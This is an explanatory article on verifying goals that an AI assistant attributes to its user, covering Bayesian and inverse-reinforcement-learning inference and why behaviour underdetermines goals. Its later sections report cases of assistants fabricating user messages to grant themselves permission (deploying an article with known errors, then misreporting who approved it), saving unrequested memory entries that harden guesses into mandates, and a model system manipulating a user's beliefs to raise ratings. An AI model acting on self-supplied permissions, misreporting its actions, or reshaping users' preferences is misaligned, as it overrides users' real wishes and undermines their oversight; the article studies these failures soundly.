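# How to verify the goals an AI assistant attributes to its user

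## What an inferred goal is and how an assistant forms one

People seldom spell out what they want when they ask an AI assistant to sort mail, edit code or shop for them. A request like "sort out my inbox" leaves most of the job unspecified, so the assistant guesses the rest from earlier messages, files and clicks. An *inferred goal* is an aim that an assistant attributes to its user without the user having stated it in those terms, whereas a *stated goal* is one the user has put into words.

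Researchers worked on inferring users' goals well before chatbots. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) formalized the problem, with email sorting as one intended use. In its model, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal, and at each turn it either helps or does nothing. One of the test systems guessed which folder a computer user was heading for and offered shortcuts to it. A wrong guess there only produced an unhelpful shortcut, but a mail assistant today can move several hundred threads because of a wrong guess, so its user has some reason to check the goal it inferred.

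Dana has such an assistant. (She is an invented user, and all figures about her are illustrative.) One day she opens the profile that the assistant keeps on her and finds three claims, none of which she recalls writing:

1. Dana wants to keep up with her mail.
2. She wants the assistant to archive threads older than 30 days.
3. She wants it to do this without asking her.

Claims (1) and (2) describe aims, one broad and one narrow. Claim (3) describes a permission, so it belongs to Dana's *mandate*, which is what she has authorised the assistant to do rather than what she might like done. She therefore has to check whether each goal in her profile is accurate and whether she authorised the assistant to act on it.

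An assistant can be right about what Dana wants without having her permission to act on it, and the reverse is also possible. Dana may want old threads out of the way but never have allowed any software to move them unasked. Or she may have ticked a box that permits automatic archiving because she was sick of newsletters, while the assistant took her to want an empty inbox. In that case the assistant has permission but will use it badly. More evidence about Dana's wishes does not settle whether she authorised the archiving, because authorising is something she does at a particular time and in particular words. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for workplace software: a goal that a system infers from behaviour should not automatically get the same status as one that its owner has endorsed.

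### From a record to a goal

Bayes' rule describes how to get from evidence about a person to a view of the person's goal. Write *g* for a candidate goal and *r* for the record, meaning whatever the assistant has seen. Then

P(*g* | *r*) = P(*r* | *g*) × P(*g*) / (the sum of the same product over all candidates)

P(*g*) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone looks at the record. P(*r* | *g*) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would have produced that record. The divisor is the same for every candidate goal, so an assistant can rank the candidates by P(*r* | *g*) × P(*g*), which is proportional to P(*g* | *r*).

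Suppose the record shows that Dana spent one afternoon archiving 40 threads by hand, nearly all of them more than a month old. The calculation below uses three candidate goals and made-up numbers.

| Candidate goal | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability given the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants old threads out of her inbox as a standing rule | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.55 |
| She was clearing up after one finished project | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.37 |
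| She has no aim concerning old mail | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.08 |

The afternoon's work all but rules out the last candidate, which began as the most probable. The odds between the standing rule and the one-off clear-up stay at 3 to 2, because both would lead to the same 40 archived threads. The rule now ranks first only because its prior was higher than the clear-up's. Behaviour often fits several goals equally well. A goal missing from the table gets no probability, even if it is the user's actual goal.

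### How a language model makes the comparison

Fern and colleagues could work with a finite list of goals because there were only so many folders or recipes a user could want. Goals expressed in ordinary language can't be fully listed, and nobody has a formula for how likely a person who wants a quieter inbox is to type a particular sentence. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a language model, a system that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. The paper calls its method GOOD, for "Goals from Open-ended Dialogue".

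The software keeps a short list of candidate goals in plain words. After each reply from the user, it prompts the model to play a person with each goal in turn, giving it the scene, the goal and the conversation so far. It then scores the user's actual reply, without having the model generate any text, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the reply's words. For example, "I want a cake" scores higher when the model plays a person who wants cocoa than when it plays one who wants noodles. Finally, the software converts each score back to a likelihood and divides it by the sum of the likelihoods for all the candidates, which amounts to Bayes' rule with equal priors.

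The list can also include an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model plays a person with no particular aim. If a user asks for something refreshing and the list offers only cocoa and noodles, the Unspecified Goal fits the reply best, and the software asks a model to propose new goals. If the Unspecified Goal still fits best, the software takes no action. The Unspecified Goal thus serves as a *baseline*, the prediction one would make about the user without the inferred goal. An inferred goal explains the user's words only if it fits them better than the baseline does. If Dana had typed "so much old stuff in here", the words would fit a wish to archive, but people with no plan for their mail make the same complaint.

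Ma and colleagues tested the scoring step by itself on multiple-choice exam questions. Each question had five answers, and a second model reworded every answer four times, which gave 20 candidate "goals". The method got a question right if the text of the correct answer was most probable under one of its own rewordings. Random guessing would get 20% of questions right. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters got 94.4% right and, oddly, the 70-billion version got only 88.3%. Adding the blank lowered both scores by one or two percentage points.

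Those results are good, but the task was easy because the right goal was always on the list and paraphrased the sentence the model was scoring. What Dana types about her inbox rarely paraphrases her aim.

To test the full GOOD method, Ma and colleagues simulated conversations about grocery shopping and household robots, without human users. GPT-4o-mini played the user from a written profile, such as someone who wants a chocolate cake and has a gluten allergy, and a language model graded the outcome. GOOD beat both a version that tracked no goals and one that simply asked a model which goal was most likely.

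A successor paper, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), replaced the role-play scores with a tournament. The model is given the conversation and two candidates, each now a set of goals, and picks the more likely one. An outright win adds two points for the winner and two against the loser, and the software estimates each candidate's win rate from the totals. By default, it treats a candidate as certain enough to act on when the estimate is at least 85% with a variance of at most 0.02. Every candidate starts with one point for and one against, so three outright wins and no losses are enough, since they bring the totals to seven for and one against, an estimate of 87.5%. This estimate measures how a candidate compares with the others on the list, not the probability that the user has those goals, so a candidate can still win when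 every candidate on the list is wrong.

Their test on 30 exam questions shows how much the list matters. The tournament found the right answer every time it was among the candidates. When a model first had to write ten candidates itself, with no guarantee that the right answer was among them, accuracy fell to 33.3%, and none of the alternatives did much better. Part of the drop must come from the questions being hard without their options, since a model that answered them directly reached only 36.7%. Still, even a perfect ranking can't identify a user's real goal if that goal isn't among the candidates.

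Ma and colleagues did use people as graders. The human grades had a correlation of 0.99 with the machine's on a subset of the shopping tasks and 0.85 on a subset of the robot tasks. But the graders judged whether a shopping cart or a list of actions suited a written profile, and neither study tested whether the system could infer a goal that a participant actually held.

### Where the guess goes

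An assistant may store its conclusion about the user's goal in a profile that later sessions load, build it into a plan, include it in the summary that replaces a long conversation, or mention it only afterwards to justify something it did. The *assistant's account* is everything it says about the user's goal in any of these places, including its visible reasoning. Dana never sees a table of candidate goals with their probabilities.

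The profile stores the guess without its probability or the alternatives. In the table above, the standing rule had a probability of 0.55 and a strong runner-up, but the profile contains only "wants the assistant to archive threads older than 30 days". Summaries can do more damage because they may also replace the evidence. One of the comparison systems in the tournament paper planned its actions from a summary alone, and a planner without the original conversation cannot check the summary for mistakes. A stored guess also influences later guesses, which is one way an assistant can become the source of the goal it reports.

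Molinaro and colleagues devote most of their paper to proposing how to store goals well. Their software would keep goals in a lasting, linked structure with a history of changes. Each entry would include its *provenance*, the record of who first introduced a claim, where, and how it changed afterwards. Their sample diagram puts endorsed goals in solid boxes and inferred goals in dotted boxes, and users can correct the inferred ones. Dana's profile shows all three claims in the same type, with nothing to mark any of them as inferred.

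### What developers tell their models to infer

An assistant needs to guess at its user's goals. Developers ask for this, and an assistant that took every request literally would be close to useless. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists what a model should attend to beyond the bare request. *Immediate desires* are the specific outcome the user is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally; a person who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed. *Final goals* are the motives behind the request. *Background desiderata* are standards the user might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect the user's *autonomy*, for instance by fixing a bug the way the user wants even if it disagrees,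 and give weight to the user's wellbeing. It should look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to fix one bug. The user probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. The final goal is a safe inference here, and it supports a remark to the user. By the same reasoning, claim (1) would entitle Dana's assistant to mention that old threads are piling up, but not necessarily to move them.

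OpenAI's counterpart, the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, counts misunderstood tasks among the risks of letting an assistant act (OpenAI, 2025). In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes the files. Under the spec, the assistant should work out which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, adds that OpenAI expects the model to fill in details by itself where instructions leave gaps, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

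OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The 2025 wording is therefore a guide to OpenAI's approach but may not match the current text.

The written rules give Dana a standard to hold her assistant to, but they are not evidence for or against her three claims. They record what the companies intend, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the constitution. Telling a model to ask when it is unsure also has a weakness, because the model judges whether it is unsure using the same inference that may have gone wrong. An assistant that gives a mistaken goal a probability of 97% will treat the request as unambiguous and won't ask.

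### Evidence from outside the assistant

What she needs is *independent evidence*: evidence that the assistant neither wrote nor influenced, and that would probably look different if the inferred goal were wrong. The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on that last condition. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds on the claim:

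odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Dana starts at even odds on claim (2). She then finds a filter she had set up in another mail program, two years before she installed the assistant, that archived threads after a month. If 40% of people who want their old threads archived have made such a filter at some point, and 5% of people who don't want this have made one, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. Her even odds become 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

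Evidence can also count against a claim. If the old filter had flagged month-old threads for a reply, Dana might put the probability of that at 2% if claim (2) is true and 10% if it is false. That ratio of 0.2 would lower even odds to 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17%.

Now suppose she asks the assistant why it made the entry and gets a fluent paragraph about her habits. If the assistant would produce such a paragraph 95 times in 100 whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 and her odds don't change. The paragraph may still be useful if it leads her to an actual message or date that she can look up, which would then be the evidence.

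The archiving filter bears strongly on claim (2) but not on claim (3). Dana trusted a rule she had written herself, but she may well want to see each batch before an assistant moves it. Evidence that she had waived this review would be a message or a setting in which she did so.

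## Why a user's behaviour does not by itself settle the goal

Dana leaves her old threads in the inbox most weeks, although she archived 40 of them one afternoon. A complete log of her mail program would show this pattern but not the reason for it. She may like to have old mail at hand, or she may want to be rid of it but keep putting the job off. An assistant that starts archiving unasked will annoy her in the first case and please her in the second.

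### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the software searches for the behaviour with the highest total. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with a *policy*, which is how likely a person is to take each action in each situation, and look for a reward function that would explain it.

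In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave one of the earliest machine-learning treatments of inferring goals from behaviour. They assumed a person who always acts optimally and described the reward functions that would make the observed behaviour optimal. There are many of these, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all actions equally good. To get a single answer, Ng and Russell picked the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). This rule selects one reward function without adding any evidence about the person.

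Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If you double every reward, or add ten to each, the person still prefers the same things in the same order. Cao and colleagues prove that a more troublesome ambiguity remains even for an observer who knows the policy perfectly. Their model person is slightly random, choosing better actions more often but every action sometimes. The reward for action *a* in situation *s* must then have the form

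f(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) − γ Σ T(*s′*|*s*, *a*) v(*s′*) + v(*s*)

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the person takes the action, T(*s′*|*s*, *a*) is the probability that it leads to situation *s′*, λ is the amount of randomness and γ is the weight of the next period relative to this one. The sum runs over all the situations that could follow. The term v(*s*) is the value of the person's whole future from situation *s* onwards. Behaviour does not reveal v, because whatever values the observer puts in, the resulting reward function produces exactly the observed policy.

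With *n* situations and *k* actions, there are *n* × *k* unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, which leaves *n* degrees of freedom in the rewards.

Suppose that Dana's inbox is crowded, that it stays crowded next week if she leaves the old threads, and that it is clear next week if she archives them. She leaves them in nine weeks out of ten. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 (all her figures are illustrative), subtracting the formula for archiving from the formula for leaving gives

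immediate advantage of leaving = log(0.9 / 0.1) − 0.9 × [v(crowded) − v(clear)]

The logarithm is 2.20. The rest depends on what one assumes about v.

| What Dana might care about | v(crowded) − v(clear) | Immediate advantage of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| She wants old threads at hand, and archiving is no effort | 2.44 | 0.00 |
| She doesn't mind how the inbox looks later, but archiving is a chore | 0 | 2.20 |
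| She would like a clear inbox, but archiving is a very big chore | −2.44 | 4.39 |

Every row predicts that she leaves the threads in nine weeks out of ten, but their predictions differ when an assistant offers to do the chore for her. She should accept if she would like a clear inbox and refuse if she wants the threads at hand.

Software that reports one answer has chosen a row through its modelling assumptions, perhaps without its makers noticing. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming that people think only of the present. Under that assumption, Dana's log implies that she finds archiving a chore and has no preference about her future inbox. Other methods assume that people care only about the situations they are in and not about the effort of acting. Leaving a thread then has no immediate advantage over archiving it, so the same log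 implies that Dana wants her old threads at hand.

### A goal together with a way of pursuing it

So far we have assumed that Dana acts in her own interest, apart from some randomness. But people also forget things, misjudge them and put them off in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore explain behaviour with two parts, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy π if p(R) = π.

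Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every situation and exactly how the environment works, it could not rule out any reward function. Watching for longer would teach it nothing. This is because any reward function R can be paired with a planner that outputs the person's policy, π, no matter which reward function it receives. Such a planner describes a person whose habits would stay the same whatever their goal.

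Several pairs fit Dana's habit of leaving old threads alone:

| Goal | Way of pursuing it |
|---|---|
| Keep old threads in the inbox | Does what serves her goal |
| Get rid of old threads | Puts off chores that have no deadline |
| Get rid of old threads | Always does whatever serves her goal worst |
| None concerning mail | Leaves things as they are out of habit |

The Dana who always defeats her own goal is an example of a general construction. For any planner p, which turns a goal R into a policy π, define its negative by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. A perfectly rational pursuer of R and a perfectly irrational pursuer of −R therefore act alike in every situation, so we cannot tell them apart by watching what they do.

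Armstrong and Mindermann give a less outlandish example from poker. Alice calls with a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds one unlikely combination of cards. If she wants money, she calls because, given the cards, Bob's hand is probably weaker. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she calls because his confident play has convinced her that his hand is stronger. Opposite goals can therefore lead to the same move when they are combined with different ways of judging Bob's hand.

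If two pairs give the same probability to everything Dana does, their likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule observing Dana doesn't change the odds between them. An observer who starts at 3 to 2 in favour of "wants the threads" over "puts off clearing them" will still be at 3 to 2 after seeing 40 threads or 4,000.

An assistant that guesses the user's goal wrongly can do much worse than it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the gap between what a course of action achieves and the best that was achievable. Whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. If the user's behaviour rules out no reward function, that reward function could be the user's.

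### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

One could reply that a person who always does the opposite of what she wants is absurd, and that a sensible observer prefers simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Their argument begins with a lower limit. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it in one short step, by applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. They then build three pairs that come close to the limit, because each needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code:

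- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
- the grabbing planner and its reward function with both signs reversed.

None of these is useful. Applied to Dana, the greedy planner amounts to "she wants to do exactly what she does", which fits any log and doesn't indicate whether she would like help with her mail.

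Reversing the signs of both the goal and the decision rule in the true pair also produces a pair that predicts the same behaviour. The reversal adds only a few characters, so if "wants the threads and acts sensibly" needs a program of 1,000 characters, "wants them gone and always defeats herself" might need 1,010. A preference for short programs therefore barely favours the true pair over the reversed one.

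The argument has two weaknesses. First, program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has fully defined, though rigging the language would be another way of assuming the answer. Second, their claim that the true pair is more complex than the useless ones is a conjecture, although the mirror-image result does not depend on it. They support the conjecture by noting how much detail a true pair must contain, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

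Yet people guess each other's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. One such assumption is that nobody consistently does the opposite of what she wants. This rules out the self-defeating Dana, but it doesn't distinguish the Dana who wants her old threads from the Dana who puts off clearing them. Both of these are ordinary people, so her assistant is more likely to mistake one for the other than to conclude that she is self-defeating.

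### When the assumed model of the user is wrong

Practical systems assume a single planner instead of considering every possible one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) explains that most use one of three models. Under *optimality*, the person always takes a best action. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Under *maximal causal entropy*, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. All three models treat people as good at getting what they want, apart from noise.

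Suppose Dana would be 1 unit better off if she archived her threads, counting all the later benefits. Her habit of putting off chores pulls her towards leaving them with a strength of 3.2 units. The net pull towards leaving them is therefore 2.2 units, and she leaves them 90% of the time. Software that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 doesn't model the habit, so it treats the full 2.2 units as a preference and infers that Dana wants her threads left alone.

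More data of this kind increases the software's confidence in a conclusion that is the opposite of the truth. The standard error of its estimate of how often she leaves threads falls from about 5 percentage points after 40 decisions to about half a point after 4,000. Skalse and Abate's framework describes what a method converges to with unlimited data, so a longer log does not correct the errors they study.

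Some wrong assumptions do no harm. Skalse and Abate derive an exact condition for when a method that would give acceptable answers under a correct model can tolerate an error in that model. It can do so only if people behave just as the model predicts for some other reward function that is equivalent to their real one, for instance because it ranks all policies in the same order. If Dana is merely more erratic than the software assumes, she acts like a steadier person with proportionally weaker preferences. The ranking is the same, so the software gets her goal right. Her procrastination fails the condition because no such rescaling turns a preference for archiving into a preference for leaving.

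*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests that even very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. It measures the error in the reward using a distance between 0 and 1 that is 0 only if two reward functions rank all policies alike. Comparing reward values directly doesn't work, because a reward of 0.001 for a clear inbox is numerically close to a reward of 0.001 for a crowded one, but they call for opposite behaviour.

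A method counts as robust only if its error stays within the limit for every reward function under consideration, so the finding shows that the error can exceed the limit but not how often it does. Still, developers can't avoid the problem by perfecting their model of people, since Skalse and Abate think a model of human behaviour with no misspecification at all will never be realistic.

### What open-ended tasks add

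The theorems deal with a known set of situations and actions. An assistant that handles mail, documents and calendars has no such list, and the user's real goal may not be among the candidates it considers. Molinaro and colleagues also point out that the evidence is about the past, while a goal is something the person wants to bring about. Dana's log covers a year when she ran projects. If she moves next month to a job handling complaints, she may need easy access to every old thread, so an assistant that correctly explained each of her past clicks could still be wrong about what she wants next.

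Users also leave goals unstated because they assume that any way of doing the task will meet them. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2026) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, and she expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, which she wants to see. She doesn't mention the centre because every route she knows goes through it. The assistant sends her by metro, so she reaches the museum without seeing the centre.

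Tulli and colleagues call a state a *bottleneck* if every route to the goal passes through it. A problem arises when a state is a bottleneck in the user's picture of the task but not in the assistant's. Their method collects the bottlenecks from all the pictures a user might have, treats each as a possible hidden subgoal, and works out which of them the assistant can achieve together. The assistant then asks the user about the bottlenecks that no plan can reach, then about as few of the others as possible. On the largest mazes they tried, this took an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for a method that asked about every bottleneck, but it saved no questions in a four-room layout.

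Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people a robot that asked one well-chosen question and another that asked about everything, and 68.5% preferred the robot that asked one question. Participants judged the robots in scenarios that the researchers had written, so the study doesn't show that the method finds goals people really hold. The method also assumes that users answer correctly, but participants' responses matched the best way of doing the task only 68.1% of the time, which is some reason to doubt that assumption.

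Dana may have a hidden subgoal of this sort. Her old mail program always showed her a batch of threads before archiving them. If she now tells a colleague "I'd love all this archived", she leaves out "after I've looked through it" because, in her experience, archiving includes that step. Her assistant can archive threads without showing them to her. The assistant can't tell from her past behaviour whether she cares about looking through them first, since the old program never let her skip it.

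Asking "is that all you need?" may not reveal the user's goal. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that such questions fail when the user left something out because of what they believe about the task. In their example, a user asks a robot for tea and gets it made from the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. They suggest using the user's plan as a clue. Suppose the user tells the robot to climb a ladder and fetch the good leaves. The robot can't climb, but it can work out the outcome the user expects, and the real goal must be some part of that outcome. The outcome also includes a ladder next to the cupboard, which the user presumably doesn't want for its own sake. The plan narrows the possible goals, but the robot still has to find out which parts of the outcome matter to the user.

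### What narrows the choice

An observer can learn more by watching a user in different situations than by watching the same situation for longer. Suppose Dana has a second account, whose server archives old threads every weekend whatever she does. Archiving by hand there has no lasting effect, so only the immediate effort should affect her choice. If archiving is no effort, she should leave the threads about half the time, since she has nothing to gain either way. If it is a chore, she should leave them 90% of the time, and if it is a very big chore, 99%. The three rows that fitted her main account equally well therefore make different predictions for this one.

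Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an observer watches an agent pursue the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two suitably different weights on the future, at most one reward function fits both sets of behaviour, up to an added constant. In practice the environments need to differ a lot, because otherwise small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

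The theorem still assumes that people act optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. If the procrastinating Dana's habit pulls with a force of 3.2 in both accounts, the observer can work out that force from the second account and correctly infer that she would like a clear inbox. But if her manager can see the second account and the habit's pull shrinks to 1 there, the same calculation leads the observer to infer that she wants a crowded inbox. The perfectly irrational Dana behaves the same way as her rational counterpart in every account she might open.

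A user's statements can help distinguish between explanations when her clicks cannot. Suppose Dana wrote to a friend, before she had the assistant, "I really must clear out this inbox." If 30% of people who put off clearing have written something like that, compared with 3% of people who want to keep their threads, the message favours procrastination by 10 to 1. The 3 to 2 odds on her wanting the threads fall to 3 to 20, or about 13%. But those percentages rest on the assumption that people mostly mean such remarks. Statements are also incomplete. Molinaro and colleagues cite research by Bond and colleagues in which people often left out objectives they later recognised as important.

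Developers can also write down their assumptions. These may be false, but the user and others can then at least dispute them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that models particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infers them together with the person's preferences. An explicit assumption may also have consequences that someone can check. If procrastinators act once a deadline arrives, a warning that the mailbox is nearly full should prompt a procrastinating Dana to clear out her old threads, whereas a Dana who wants to keep them would rather pay for more space.

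Claim (2) in Dana's profile, that she wants threads older than 30 days archived, therefore rests partly on her log and partly on assumptions about people built into the software. Another year of the same log would describe her habits more precisely but would not test those assumptions. To check the claim, Dana needs evidence that fits one of the competing explanations better than the others, such as her message to the friend or what she did when the mailbox last filled up.

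## How an assistant becomes the source of the goal it reports

Dana's message to her friend counts as evidence because she wrote it before she had the assistant. Later records are harder to judge because the assistant writes some of them and influences others. Suppose Dana asks the assistant why it archives her old threads without being asked, and it cites a line from one of its summaries that says, "Dana approved automatic archiving." If that line began as the assistant's guess or mistake, the approval is a *self-supplied mandate*, a goal or permission that an assistant attributes to its user but that comes only from the assistant's own words or influence.

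### Messages that the user never wrote

The programmer Gareth Dwyer runs Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for software work, with its permission prompts switched off. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026), he describes asking it in January to preview an article and list the five worst typos or errors. Claude found five, then wrote a message as if it were Dwyer, saying that the typos were intentional and that it should deploy the article. It published the draft with all five mistakes. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, Claude replied that Dwyer had written the message. It then corrected the article and published it again.

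In his other example, Claude didn't finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to rerun it for the missing routes. It then answered its own question, thanking itself and adding that "Dwyer" would look them up by hand. Here it invented a plan, whereas in the earlier example it had invented a permission.

In April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added cases from other people. A Reddit user had posted a conversation in which Claude wrote an instruction to tear down an H100, a costly processor for AI work, and then claimed that the instruction came from the user. Another person's Claude asked whether it should commit its progress (save it to the project's permanent history) and treated its own words as the user's approval.

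People disagree about the cause. A chat model processes a conversation as one long text, with markers showing who wrote each part. The surrounding software, or *harness*, inserts the markers, passes on the user's messages and runs the tools. Dwyer thought the harness was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why Claude attributed them to him so confidently. After his post spread, several readers questioned this, because people had reported similar mix-ups with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The mix-ups seemed to happen mostly when a conversation was near the maximum length the model can handle. Dwyer added these objections to his post.

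If the readers are right, the harness may label everything correctly while the model still mistakes its own text for the user's. The wording of the invented messages slightly supports their view, because the thanks and small talk about flights read more like something a customer would type than like a model's working notes.

The raw transcript would show whether "Please deploy" carries the user's label or the assistant's. If the model misread a correctly labelled transcript, it will show that Dana never approved anything. But if the harness mislabelled the message, the transcript contains the same error, and she needs another record, such as a copy of what her own device sent.

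Nobody can tell from these cases how common the problem is. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months. He suspects that people notice it only when an assistant gives itself permission to do something bad.

### Guesses that turn into facts

An assistant can also supply the goal itself, without inventing a message, by recording a guess and later reading it as something the user said. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited the profiles that ChatGPT builds of its users. Eighty people used their right of access under European data-protection law to get copies of their ChatGPT histories, which they donated to the researchers. In 65 of these histories, ChatGPT had saved entries to its *memory*, the store of facts it carries from one conversation into the next. There were 2,050 entries, from 1,058 conversations.

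In 84 entries, or 4%, the entry followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or change something. ChatGPT started the other 96% itself. The researchers detected requests by searching for expressions such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed some indirect ones, but hardly enough to make requested entries the majority. OpenAI's documentation allows ChatGPT to save details that might be useful later without being asked.

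Much of what it saved was about users' goals and other desires. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, sort the 2,050 entries by the mental states they described. About half (52%) described at least one, and 73% of those, or roughly 780 entries, recorded a desire, a category that includes goals, preferences, wishes and aspirations. Nearly every user with a saved memory had at least one entry that recorded a desire.

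Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the entries ChatGPT saved are "directly grounded in user context". This figure measures how many of the words in an entry also occur in the user's history, which includes entries ChatGPT had saved earlier. The overlap fell to 63% when the researchers counted only the user's own messages from the same conversation, and to 47% when they counted only the message that set off the entry. They suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. If so, a guess could end up as evidence for itself. Word overlap is also a poor guide to meaning, since "Dana wants her old mail archived" and "Dana never wants her old mail archived" differ by a single word.

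The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history.

| GPT-4o's rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, or a paraphrase or summary | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 entries and agreed with the model about 94% of the time, so ChatGPT's memory was mostly faithful. The ratings may be a little too high, because they too counted earlier memories as part of the history, and an entry that repeated an old mistake could pass as well supported. But some low-rated entries may have been accurate, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access.

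One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. The model rated this as weakly supported, although most people would probably make the same guess. Another user asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to something more interesting, and it saved that the occupation was now creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message had not mentioned fashion, so the new job presumably came from ChatGPT, but the entry doesn't show this.

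For example, Dana's assistant might note that she would probably like old threads archived, then summarize this as "Dana wants old threads archived", which drops the word "probably". Its next plan begins "As Dana asked, archive old threads", which turns a wish into a request. The assistant made both changes without any input from Dana.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, call this kind of failure *authority promotion*. An agent saves something it came across while working and later treats it as if the user had authorized it. In their example, a traveller named Alice asks for an economy flight under $250, and the booking site shows a banner recommending business class for $40 more. If the software that ranks the flights treats the banner as Alice's preference, it may pass a business-class ticket to the software that books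 them. If it also saved that preference, the agent would plan her next trip around a preference she never had. Wu, Liu and colleagues argue for this classification but don't measure how often each kind of failure occurs.

### Influence that makes the report come true

An assistant may also change the user until a false report becomes accurate. By the time anyone checks, the user sincerely agrees with it.

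Standard models of assistance give the user one fixed reward function, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets it change. At each moment *t*, the person is in a *cognitive state* θ*ₜ*, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they rate what happens. The system's actions can change this state as well as the world, so the person may rate the same action differently next month.

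To say that a system influenced someone, one has to say compared with what. Carroll and colleagues compare it with a system that does nothing. A system influences a person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | the system's behaviour) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | doing nothing)

A system influences a person, for better or worse, if the person's states are likely to develop differently with the system than without it. Applying this definition requires knowing how Dana's wishes would have developed if she had never installed the assistant, which she can't observe directly.

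In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't believe in them and rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system tries to maximise the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, its total is −100 after one round of conspiracy theories, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over any period longer than two rounds, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, although the original Bob would have wanted it never to start.

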